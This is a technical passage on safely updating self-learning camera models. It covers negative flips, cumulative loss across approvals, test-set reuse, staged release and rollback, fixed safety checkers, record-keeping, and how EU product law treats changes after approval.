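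According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what AI test results support, a result applies only to the tested version, but evaluators can often reuse task definitions and reference standards after an update. A maker can run each candidate on the stored crack images without paying for new labels, though reuse causes other problems, discussed below.

### Negative flips

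A candidate can be more accurate on average and still cause negative flips, failing on images that the old model got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

NFR = (number of images that were right before and are wrong now) / (number of test images)

The change in accuracy is the share of images on which an update corrects an error minus the share on which it introduces one, so accuracy can barely change even when both shares are large. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would therefore introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

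They then measured flips after several kinds of update, with and without a remedy called focal distillation. The table gives flips as a percentage of test images from ImageNet.

| Update | Error before | Error after | Negative flips | Error after, with remedy | Negative flips, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | 30.2 | 30.3 | 6.4 | 30.5 | 2.4 |
| Larger network | 30.2 | 25.9 | 4.9 | 26.5 | 2.9 |
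| Twice as many training images | 28.6 | 23.7 | 4.0 | 24.8 | 2.9 |
| 500 new classes added | 19.3 | 23.7 | 8.1 | 25.1 | 7.4 |

The larger network corrected the old model's errors on about 9.3% of the images but introduced new errors, called negative flips, on 4.9%. A facility that had tuned its sorting machinery to the old model's behaviour might notice the new errors before the improvements. Even when the team fine-tuned networks from the same pretrained model on photographs of plants and animals, they found 7.8% negative flips between two runs.

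Focal distillation adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the new model's raw scores differ from the old model's. The penalty is six times as heavy on training images that the old model got right, so the new model copies the old one mainly where the old one was correct. This usually lowers accuracy slightly, and it barely helped when the update added new classes. It also needs correct labels to identify the images that the old model got right, which a camera learning without labels doesn't have. Averaging 16 networks cut negative flips (images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) to 1.7% and reduced the error, but it needs 16 times the computation.

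It is hard to predict which images will flip. Yan and colleagues found that images that flipped tended to have uncertain predictions, but so did many that didn't. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with language models, where the usefulness of a warning signal depended mainly on the task. To limit flips, a maker has to count them on labelled images. The release rule can then set a limit on flips separately from average accuracy and list images that every update must get right.

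### Small losses that add up

A release test has to allow some loss, because no finite test can rule out a very small loss. If each update may be half a point worse than the version before it, ten updates can lower the score by five points even though every one of them passed. Statisticians call the same problem bio-creep in drug trials that only require each new drug to be nearly as good as the last.

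*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) used simulations to study policies for approving updates. It responded to an FDA proposal to let manufacturers get approval in advance for a procedure for making changes (the section on product law covers the proposal's later form). The simulated classifier was judged on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

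In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the model in use on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. Each change was acceptable on its own, but together they made the model worse on both measures. In another simulation, the candidates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows average sensitivity at the end of each simulation, in per cent. Specificity was almost the same.

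| Approval rule | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then go up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Compare with every approved model, within an error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 |

The rule that compared each candidate only with the latest version allowed the slow decline. Comparing only with the first version prevented it, but in the other simulation it let the model lose much of its improvement, because a candidate could be far worse than the latest version and still beat the first. Comparing each candidate with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

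That rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 time steps. Each test uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test drops out of the window. With an unlimited window, the budget would run down and approvals would almost stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, while an automatic rule handles the updates in between.

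Cautious rules also delay good updates. When the simulated maker retrained on a growing data set, sensitivity ended at about 95% to 96% under every updating rule, but its average over the whole run was 92.2% when the maker accepted every update and 82.5% under the rule with the error budget.

### An error budget for the life of the product

Release tests run into the same problem as daily drift tests: if each has a 5% chance of passing a bad candidate, the chance that at least one of 50 bad candidates passes is 92%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, limit this risk for the whole life of a system. As in the simple confidence sequence described earlier, each test gets a smaller share of a fixed total than the one before, but the shares shrink more slowly. Leaving aside a small reserve, update number r gets

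δ(r) = 6δ / (π²r²)

where δ is the total risk. The team freezes each version before testing it and uses new data every time.

With a total risk of 5%, the first update is allowed a 3% chance of wrongly passing, and the tenth a 0.03% chance. In the earlier example, where exactly one model is right on 4% of images and the test must rule out a one-point loss, the first update needs about 3,000 images, the tenth about 7,300 and the 365th about 13,800. This number grows slowly enough to be practical for daily updates. If the camera only accepts or rejects parts, people would have to label about 550 images on which the models disagree for the 365th update.

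Sun and colleagues tested the method on AI agents that analyse drug studies and product experiments. Without it, the rate of false positive decisions reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other, against a target of 5%. With it, the rate stayed at or below 4.5%. They could simulate as much test data as they wanted, and they knew the correct answers. A camera maker can generate synthetic images, but it would have to show that a model's errors on them resemble its errors on real parts.

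Drift weakens all of these guarantees. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, every candidate was worse on average than the model in use, but some looked better at certain times. The rule with the error budget approved some of these, and average sensitivity over the run was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when the model was never updated. This is a problem for self-learning cameras, since drift is the main reason for letting them learn. The result of a test on July's images may not hold in December.

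### Choosing the best of many candidates

Makers often train several candidates and pick the one with the highest test score, but that score is partly luck. Suppose 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the old model, and chance shifts each measured difference by about 0.4 points, as in the 2,500-image test. If those shifts are independent, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 0.75 points better than the old model.

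Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often a gain on validation data fails to appear on data held back from the start. The study used five collections of data sets, mostly tables of numbers rather than images, and tested a rule that accepted any gain on the validation data. In 12.5% to 25.6% of acceptances, the new model was no better, or was worse, on the held-back data. This happened with 38% to 64% of gains of half a point or less, but with at most 4% of gains of more than two points.

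The proposed remedy splits the labelled data into three parts, chooses a candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It accepts an update only if the lower end of the estimated range for the gain exceeds a set margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. It also rejects many small but real improvements, which seems reasonable where replacing a working model carries its own risks.

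### When a test set wears out

A test set also becomes less reliable when developers use its results to plan the next candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then kept the attributes that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and built a classifier from 500 of them. It scored over 63% on the test set and about 50% on fresh data.

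A camera that automatically tests candidate updates until one passes can make a test set unreliable through reuse much faster than a person can. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than allowed and tested them on the same 2,048 examples. A candidate passed in 97.5% of trials without a correction for the number of attempts, and in 3.0% with the correction.

Renggli and colleagues calculate in advance how many tests a test set can support. Measuring the accuracy of 32 successive models to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, takes about 63,000 labelled images if the developers never see the results. If developers learn after each test whether the model passed, the number rises to about 157,000, because 32 pass-or-fail results can form 2³² different sequences and each could lead to different models. If they replace the test set after the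 first pass, 63,000 is still enough, because the only feedback until then is a series of failures. The researchers' tool alerts developers when the set has served its planned number of tests, and they can then use the old images for development.

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, a method for reusing one test set for longer. Developers choose a measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the test data. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the test images. If they differ, it returns the test figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget. In the random-data experiment, this stopped the classifier from exploiting the test set. However, the threshold there was 4 percentage points, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by about that much.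 That error is too large for a release test that has to detect a one-point loss.

### Evidence that reuse can be less harmful

Researchers have tuned models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for about a decade. To see how much this had distorted the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

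The pattern of the losses suggests that reusing the old test images was not the main cause. The models' ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. How people selected the new pictures mattered much more. When the team kept only the new pictures that the most labellers had matched to the class, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set instead of about 12 points lower.

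Recht and colleagues caution that reusing a test set could still have lowered every model's true accuracy by a similar amount, and their comparison would not show this. Their result also comes from large test sets and models whose scores often differ by several points. Small errors matter much more in a release test that looks for a one-point difference on 2,500 images. An old test set may therefore still be useful for ranking models that differ clearly, but its absolute score is a poor guide to accuracy at a new site.

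### A model that changes with every image

All these tests assume that the model stays the same during testing and use. A camera that records 25 frames a second and updates its model after each one changes the model every 40 milliseconds. Running 2,500 test images at the same speed takes 100 seconds, during which the camera makes another 2,500 updates. A faster processor would help, but testing every update would mean using the same test images about two million times a day. Fresh images from the site would need labels, and a person takes seconds to label each one.

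The maker could try to test the update rule instead of each set of weights, but this is harder. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) show that it is fundamentally hard to measure how well a learning algorithm performs across the data sets it might learn from when data is limited, although the accuracy of one trained model is easy to measure with enough held-out data. Assuming that the algorithm is stable doesn't remove the difficulty, unless it is so stable that the resulting models hardly vary.

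For a self-learning camera, one complete deployment counts as a single trial of the update rule. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1% of deployments collapse takes about 300 full-length runs without a collapse. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues described earlier, the new method never fell below 5% accuracy in 100 runs, so its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. Those runs also covered only one type of fog and one set of photographs.

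In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) compute in advance a region of weights in which every model meets a given specification, and move any update that falls outside the region back into it. The guarantee holds whatever data or learning method produced the update, so the system needs no new test each time. But it covers only what the specification covers. A specification based on stored crack images would protect the model's performance on those images, but not on a new kind of crack.

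A maker can also separate learning from updating, as in the earlier example of a camera that updates only on Sundays. The model in use then stays fixed between tests, but the camera may take days to adjust to a change in the light.

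## How updates are released, limited and reversed

A candidate model that passes its release test has worked only on stored images, not in the installation that will use it. Careful makers therefore introduce it in steps, first running it without acting on its output and then deploying it on a few units. They also need a way to withdraw it, and limits that still hold if every test has missed a fault.

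### Shadow running

In shadow running, the candidate model receives the same live images as the model in use, and the software records its predictions without acting on them. On a weld camera, for example, the old model keeps operating the reject arm while the software only logs the candidate's predictions. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that this exposes a candidate to real batch sizes, which a fixed offline test doesn't. Batch size can determine whether a vision network works if the network re-estimates its normalisation statistics from each batch.

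*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many faults shadow running catches that isolated tests miss, using a simulated robot arm whose skills were updated to new versions. Of the faults found before activation, isolated tests caught 60% and only shadow running caught the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case in which the robot kept retrying a movement, because that fault appeared only under live timing.

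The log from shadow running shows where the two models disagree, but it contains no correct labels, so people still have to label a sample of the disagreements to find out which model is right. The log also can't show what would have happened if the candidate's decisions had been acted on. If inspectors look only at rejected parts, they never see the parts that only the candidate would have rejected. The candidate also has to stay frozen from the start of shadow running until its release, or the released version will not be the one that people checked.

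### Release to part of a fleet

A staged release, which software engineers call a canary release, puts the candidate model into use on only a small share of units or images. Whether this reveals a fault depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose a maker has 1,000 cameras running day and night, and an update causes a serious fault once in 10,000 camera-hours on average. If 20 cameras get the update, the maker must wait about two months for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Updating all 1,000 cuts the wait to 30 hours but exposes the whole fleet to the fault.

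Frequent faults appear much sooner. According to Tesla's chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the company sent new driver-assistance software to a limited group of early-access cars late on 23 October 2021. Customers began reporting false collision warnings and false emergency braking the next morning. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* reports that Tesla rolled the update back and that the fault affected 11,704 vehicles. The cause was a software error that could produce negative speed readings for other vehicles, not anything the cars had learned. A much smaller first group would probably have revealed the same fault within days.

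Staged release can also hold back good updates. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first sends 20% of incoming cases to a retrained model, then sends it all of them while the old model keeps predicting in the background. The system keeps the new model only if it does clearly better on the cases that exactly one of the two models gets right. The team tested this on 13 data streams, such as flight and weather records, none of them images. The trial rejected many models that would have helped, so removing it, and with it any possibility of rollback, improved the overall score on 11 streams and worsened it on one.

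That score weights all errors equally and counts each retraining as only one error. This suits predicting flight delays better than detecting cracks, where one bad update can do more harm than many good ones prevent. The time a trial takes is a more serious concern. With the team's default settings, the system adopts a new model about 6,390 cases after a change begins, including 2,400 spent waiting for late labels. If conditions change again before then, the system never catches up.

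### One shared model or many different ones

When all units share a model, results from the first 20 cameras provide evidence about the other 980, but all the units can also fail together. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that a shared model version can cause correlated errors across a fleet.

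Cameras that learn separately are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, but a staged release then reveals little about how the remaining cameras will perform, because each has a different model. If a release test needs 2,500 labelled images, as in the earlier example, testing 1,000 different models takes 2.5 million images for each round of updates. A maker can avoid most of this testing by giving every camera the same weights and letting each site adjust only something simple, such as an alarm threshold within a range the maker has already tested.

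### What rollback needs

Rollback returns a system to an earlier version of its model, so that version must have been stored. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle, argues that rollback should restore the whole recorded configuration, not just the model. For a camera, this configuration includes the normalisation statistics, templates, thresholds and image-processing software. A camera that restores July's weights but keeps December's threshold is running a combination that nobody has tested.

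Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping old versions of a model. Thirty copies of a network with 100 MB of weights take 3 GB. With a method like Tent, which changes less than 1% of the parameters, saving only the changed parameters takes under 1 MB per version.

A rollback also needs a trigger, such as a drift alarm or a run of errors in a labelled sample. Sadeghian and colleagues found that, when labels are late, withdrawing a new model because it often disagrees with the old one is harmful. After a real change, a correct new model disagrees with an outdated one almost all the time. Their system instead checks whether the new model gives every case the same answer while the old model's answers to those cases still vary. If labels haven't arrived by a deadline, the system withdraws the new model so that an unchecked version can't stay in service by default.

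The time limit matters because rollback does not undo decisions already made. If a camera system inspects five parts a second and takes ten minutes to detect a faulty update and revert it, it will have inspected 3,000 parts with the faulty model. The plant can recheck those parts only if it knows which ones they are and hasn't shipped them.

Someone must also decide in advance what happens while an updated model is out of use. A door reader can ask for a passcode, and a factory can stop the line or send parts to human inspectors. The usual choice is to go back to the old model, but it may work poorly if the lighting has changed since it was trained. Sadeghian and colleagues block retraining for a set period after an ordinary failed trial, unless the old model's accuracy drops severely.

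Even a prepared rollback can fail. In the robot simulations, Qin and colleagues disturbed the sensors, objects or motors after an upgrade, and about 80% of rollbacks restored a safe, working state. They estimated from their logs that the rate would have been 58% if new versions had been activated without first checking that they could be withdrawn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends full deployment only after the maker has tested both rollback and monitoring.

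### Separate learning and corrupted data

If 1,000 cameras have learned separately, the only version they have in common is the one they shipped with. Restoring that version on every camera is simple but erases everything they learned, including useful adjustments to each site. The alternative is to find the last good version of each camera's model, which requires a separate history of tests and alarms for each camera.

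If the system has stored mislabelled or malicious images, restoring the old weights helps only until the next update, when the model learns the same mistake from the same images. The maker has to work out when the data became corrupted and discard the data and model versions from that point on.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested this with flight records. Their filter caught 99.9% of blatant corruption and kept those cases away from the drift detector. If corruption appears while a new model is on trial and leads to a rollback, the system allows no retraining until 200 consecutive cases look clean or a time limit expires. The filter caught only 0.5% of subtle corruption, and a drift detector needed 4,167 cases to detect it. The system rolled back in 22 of 30 runs after the subtle corruption began, but its improvement over never retraining was only about a quarter of that from simple retraining.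 The result shows that a rollback can work as designed and leave most of the loss in place, but not that rollback itself did harm, because the team attributes part of the gap to its system's smaller training sets.

### Frozen layers, capped weights and scheduled resets

Tests and alarms can miss a fault, so some designs restrict how updates can change the model. The simplest restriction is to freeze most layers. This saves memory and limits forgetting, but it doesn't limit the model's answers much, because a small change to certain parameters can alter all of them. Tent updates less than 1% of the parameters and still collapsed in the long runs described earlier.

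A cap on weight changes can guarantee that a model will keep rejecting a known defect. Suppose a one-layer model computes a crack score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and rejects a part if the score exceeds 1.5. With weights of 1 and 0.5, a stored crack image with features of 2 and 1 scores 2.5. If neither weight may move more than 0.2 from these values, the score can fall by at most 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, to 1.9, so the model will still reject the part. With a cap of 0.4, the score could fall to 1.3, and the model could accept it.

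Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling apply this reasoning to whole networks to compute the safe region of weights described earlier. The possible error grows from layer to layer, so in a deep network the calculation greatly overestimates it and allows almost no change to the early layers. In their test on small colour photographs, they updated only the final layer after the first task. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error, notes the same limit on depth.

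A scheduled reset limits how long bad learning can last. A camera that records 25 frames a second, learns in batches of 64 and resets every 1,000 updates returns to its original weights about every 43 minutes. Lim and colleagues compared scheduled resets with their own adaptive resets on the hard level of the CCC benchmark, using EATA without its penalty against forgetting. Accuracy was 0.3% without resets, 9.8% with scheduled resets and 17.1% with adaptive resets. The unadapted model scored 1.3%.

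Adaptive resets keep a model more accurate than full resets at fixed intervals do, but they are a weaker safety limit. They rely on the model's own predictions to detect a problem, and a partial reset leaves some of the learned weights in place. A maker could use adaptive resets for accuracy and add full resets at fixed intervals for safety.

### A fixed checker that can override the model

A separate component that doesn't learn can also override the one that does. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the classic design, which engineers developed partly to update control systems safely while they were running. It has a high-performance controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of safeguard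 when the learned part can't be fully verified.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to obstacle detection in a simulated car. The checker uses laser distance measurements and a conventional algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, it would detect any obstacle at least half a metre tall at 30 metres. This guarantee sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

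The team made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle, either in the car's own lane or in the next one, and ran each test ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With fixed checker | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With checker that also uses learned lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

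The plain checker prevented every collision but usually stopped for obstacles that weren't in the way. Giving it the learned system's lane positions avoided most of these stops. Bansal and colleagues allow this because lane detection doesn't depend on obstacle detection in their system, and they assume that the lanes are correct. In a model that keeps learning, an update to layers that serve both tasks could degrade both, so a maker would have to recheck that the two are still independent.

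The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. More fundamentally, a fixed checker works only for hazards that a simple rule can recognise. Such a rule can recognise a solid object in the road but may not recognise a hairline crack. The plant wouldn't need a learned model if a simple rule could find every crack.

### The Navy prototype

Goodman and colleagues' 2023 prototype, which has the reserve and active sets of weights described earlier, combines several safeguards. Several small networks classify each image, and a manager network combines their answers using seven kinds of trust score, such as the gap between the two highest class probabilities or the image's similarity to the training images.

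The safety layer checks both the images and the system's performance. It spots unfamiliar images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. A second monitor compares the trust scores with the system's requirements and uses a fixed test set to check for forgetting. This monitor can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down. Two other components would generate likely future images and predict when the system will fail, but the team left testing them for later.

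On rotated digits, the reconstruction error rose as the digits turned further from the training angles. In the slowly changing stream, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept accuracy up, and the monitor raised an alarm for the versions that replaced their data slowly or not at all. These results are encouraging, but the monitor can't measure accuracy on live images. It relies instead on trust scores, some of which could stay high after a collapse.

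The prototype's assessment of its own learning is also not fully independent, because the retraining component updates the manager, which is part of the assessment system, as well as the networks. Once the active weights replace the reserved ones, the two sets are identical, and the paper describes no archive of older versions to restore.

Qin and colleagues later tested a fuller sequence, with compatibility checks, isolated tests, shadow running, monitoring and rollback. After six rounds of upgrades, an average of 60% of activations were unsafe when every new version went straight into use, compared with none under the full sequence. Task success was 67.4% with the full sequence and 72.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the team planted the faults in ready-made versions, so the test did not cover mistakes that a system learns from live images.

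### Records and privacy

After an accident, an investigator needs to know which model made the decision and how it came to be in use.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Full configuration of that unit at that time | Which version made the decision |
| Image, prediction and confidence | Whether that version gives the same answer again |
| Images and labels or pseudo-labels behind each update | Where a learned mistake came from |
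| Release criteria, test images and results | What the maker knew before release |
| Name of the approver, or the automatic rule, with the date | Who or what let the update through |

A camera that updates its model after every frame, at 25 frames a second, produces 2.16 million versions a day. The maker can avoid storing them all by saving an occasional version and every image since, then rerunning the updates to recreate the version it needs. The rerun has to use the same image order and the same random numbers, because methods such as CoTTA reset weights at random. At 100 kilobytes per image, storing the images takes 216 GB a day for one camera.

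Keeping the images can conflict with privacy law if they show identifiable people. Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, with exceptions such as when the data is needed for legal claims. Photographs of welds rarely raise the issue, but a door reader or roadside camera collects faces and number plates all day, and those images may be needed for a dispute that begins years later.

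Deleting a single training image can make it impossible to reproduce any later version of the model by rerunning the updates. Blurring faces in the images changes the input, so the rerun may produce different weights. A maker can save complete versions more often and delete the images used between them. An investigator could then still test how a saved version behaves, but might never find out which images caused a mistake.

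## What product law allows to change after approval

Limiting what a camera's model may learn and keeping records of it is a legal duty for some cameras, or soon will be, and only good practice for the rest. In the European Union, the AI Act covers AI systems in general and the Machinery Regulation covers industrial machines. In the United States, the FDA reviews medical software. All three allow changes that the maker planned in advance, but they differ on who checks the plan and what happens when a system learns something outside it.

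### Which cameras the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, which helps interpret the Act but imposes no duties, describes adaptiveness as self-learning that lets a system change during use. Because the definition says "may", a locked model is also an AI system, and learning after deployment doesn't by itself put a system in a stricter category.

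The provisions on learning apply only to "high-risk" systems, a status that depends on how a system is used. Annex III of the Act lists some high-risk uses, including safety components in the operation of road traffic, so a roadside camera may qualify. It also lists remote biometric identification, but this excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a door reader that compares a visitor with one stored face. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Most software that reads X-rays falls in this group.

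The law is less clear for factory inspection. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides that systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that checks the print on bottle labels is clearly not a safety component. A weld camera might not be one when it inspects shelf brackets, but it could be one when it inspects pressure vessels, because a missed crack could kill someone.

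### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The provider is the company that markets the system under its own name. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) also exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

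The provider of a learning camera can describe the update rule, cap how far the weights may move and state the range in which performance will stay. It can't list the future weights, because they depend on images the camera hasn't taken yet. Recital 128 supports reading the exemption as covering changes specified in this way. It describes the exempt changes as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and adds that the conformity assessment must have covered them.

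The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. A provider might promise only that overall accuracy will stay above 95%. The inspection system in the earlier example would have stayed above 95% while missing far more cracks. Since the exemption covers planned changes in performance as well as in the model, an assessor could reasonably insist on a separate limit for each dangerous kind of error. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could specify how much detail is needed.

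Annex IV requires the provider to describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical means of keeping the system compliant as it changes. The provider must also include dated and signed test reports, including for the planned changes. If a camera updates every minute, people can sign test reports for the update rule, but hardly for each update. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list the planned changes, so a buyer should be able to find out from the manual that the system learns.

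Who examines the plan depends on what the system is used for. The provider of a roadside camera carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outsider may never have examined a change "determined in advance". An outside body must assess remote face identification unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. Medical devices go through the assessment required by medical device law.

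Outside assessors will need expertise in the types of AI system they examine. The European Union's amending law lists the types they can apply to assess, with one code for systems that process images and video and another for systems that "learn from their environment". An assessor that examines a self-learning camera would presumably need both codes.

The hardest case is a system whose learning takes it outside the planned changes. If a collapse pushes accuracy below the planned range, the provider did not foresee the change and the system may no longer comply, so both parts of the definition of a substantial modification appear to be met. The modification has then happened overnight without anyone deciding to make it. Repeating the conformity assessment on a collapsed model would be pointless, and the sensible response is to stop using it and return to an earlier version. Rollback is therefore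 close to a legal necessity for a learning system, even though Article 43 doesn't mention it.

A user that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. A hospital could do this by retraining the system in a way the plan doesn't cover. The 2026 amendment adds detail on what the original provider must then give the new provider, including the technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

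### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15 has a specific rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations. They must also address any such feedback loop with suitable countermeasures. The rule fits the earlier example of the factory whose inspectors looked only at rejected parts, and it probably also covers training on pseudo-labels.

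The same article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data. The provider declares the system's accuracy in the instructions. The article sets no figures and leaves details such as how many cracks a camera may miss, or how long a test of the update rule must run, to standards.

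Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to prescribe a template for these plans. In 2026 the European Union instead required it to publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. With this flexibility, the provider of a self-learning camera could propose to monitor only confidence scores, which can stay high after a collapse. Article 72 doesn't expressly require any labelled images, so an assessor who wanted them would have to argue that they are needed to show that the system still complies, which is the article's purpose.

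### When these rules apply

The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the dates as of December 2026, along with those for machinery.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Act's definition of an AI system | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
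| AI Act's high-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The articles on reassessment and monitoring have little effect before the later dates. They are not postponed themselves, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed.

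A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't specify whether learning counts as such a change. If "design" means the update rule, a camera first sold in November 2027 could keep its exemption even though its weights changed every day, while a locked camera would lose its exemption after one significant redesign. An authority might well object to that result. For a roadside camera used by a public authority, the exemption would last only until the 2030 deadline.

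### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the published text, according to a table of the changes by IBF Solutions, a machine-safety software company.

The regulation singles out systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A safety function serves to reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A camera that stops a robot when someone steps into its path performs a safety function, but one that sorts bottles by colour normally doesn't, even if it keeps learning.

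Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists self-evolving safety systems, whether they are sold separately or built into a machine. A notified body (an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products) must take part in assessing everything in Part A, as the minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm. The manufacturer can choose between three procedures: the body examines a representative specimen and issues a type certificate valid for up to five years, approves and supervises the manufacturer's quality system, or verifies a single machine.

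When a notified body verifies a single machine, it examines the model as it is on the day of the visit. If the system keeps adapting to its site, the findings would soon apply only to an earlier model, unless the body also examined the update rule. A machine doesn't need another outside assessment just because it contains a safety component, if that component is sold separately and a notified body has already assessed it.

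### Whether a trained but locked model counts

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the term includes models that were trained before sale and then frozen. In its view, the risk comes from behaviour that emerged through training, and the regulation is more about what a system can do than when it learned to do it. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so a broad reading would bring it business, but its argument should still be judged on its merits.

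It has some support in the regulation. Recital 54 attributes the stricter treatment to data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen neural network can have all of these. The phrase "using machine learning approaches" also fits a frozen network.

Other passages support the narrow reading. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model can't learn, although arguably nobody "programmed" it in the ordinary sense. Annex III of the regulation requires the risk assessment to include hazards that may arise during the product's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. This requirement would make little sense if the product stopped evolving before it was sold. On balance, the narrow reading fits the wording better, because "self-evolving" describes what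 a product does and a frozen model does not evolve.

The dispute matters most for cameras that detect people. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices that detect the presence of persons, and a manufacturer may assess these itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A locked person-detecting camera falls under Part B on the narrow reading, but on Intertek's reading it falls under Part A, where the assessment must involve a notified body whatever standards the manufacturer has applied.

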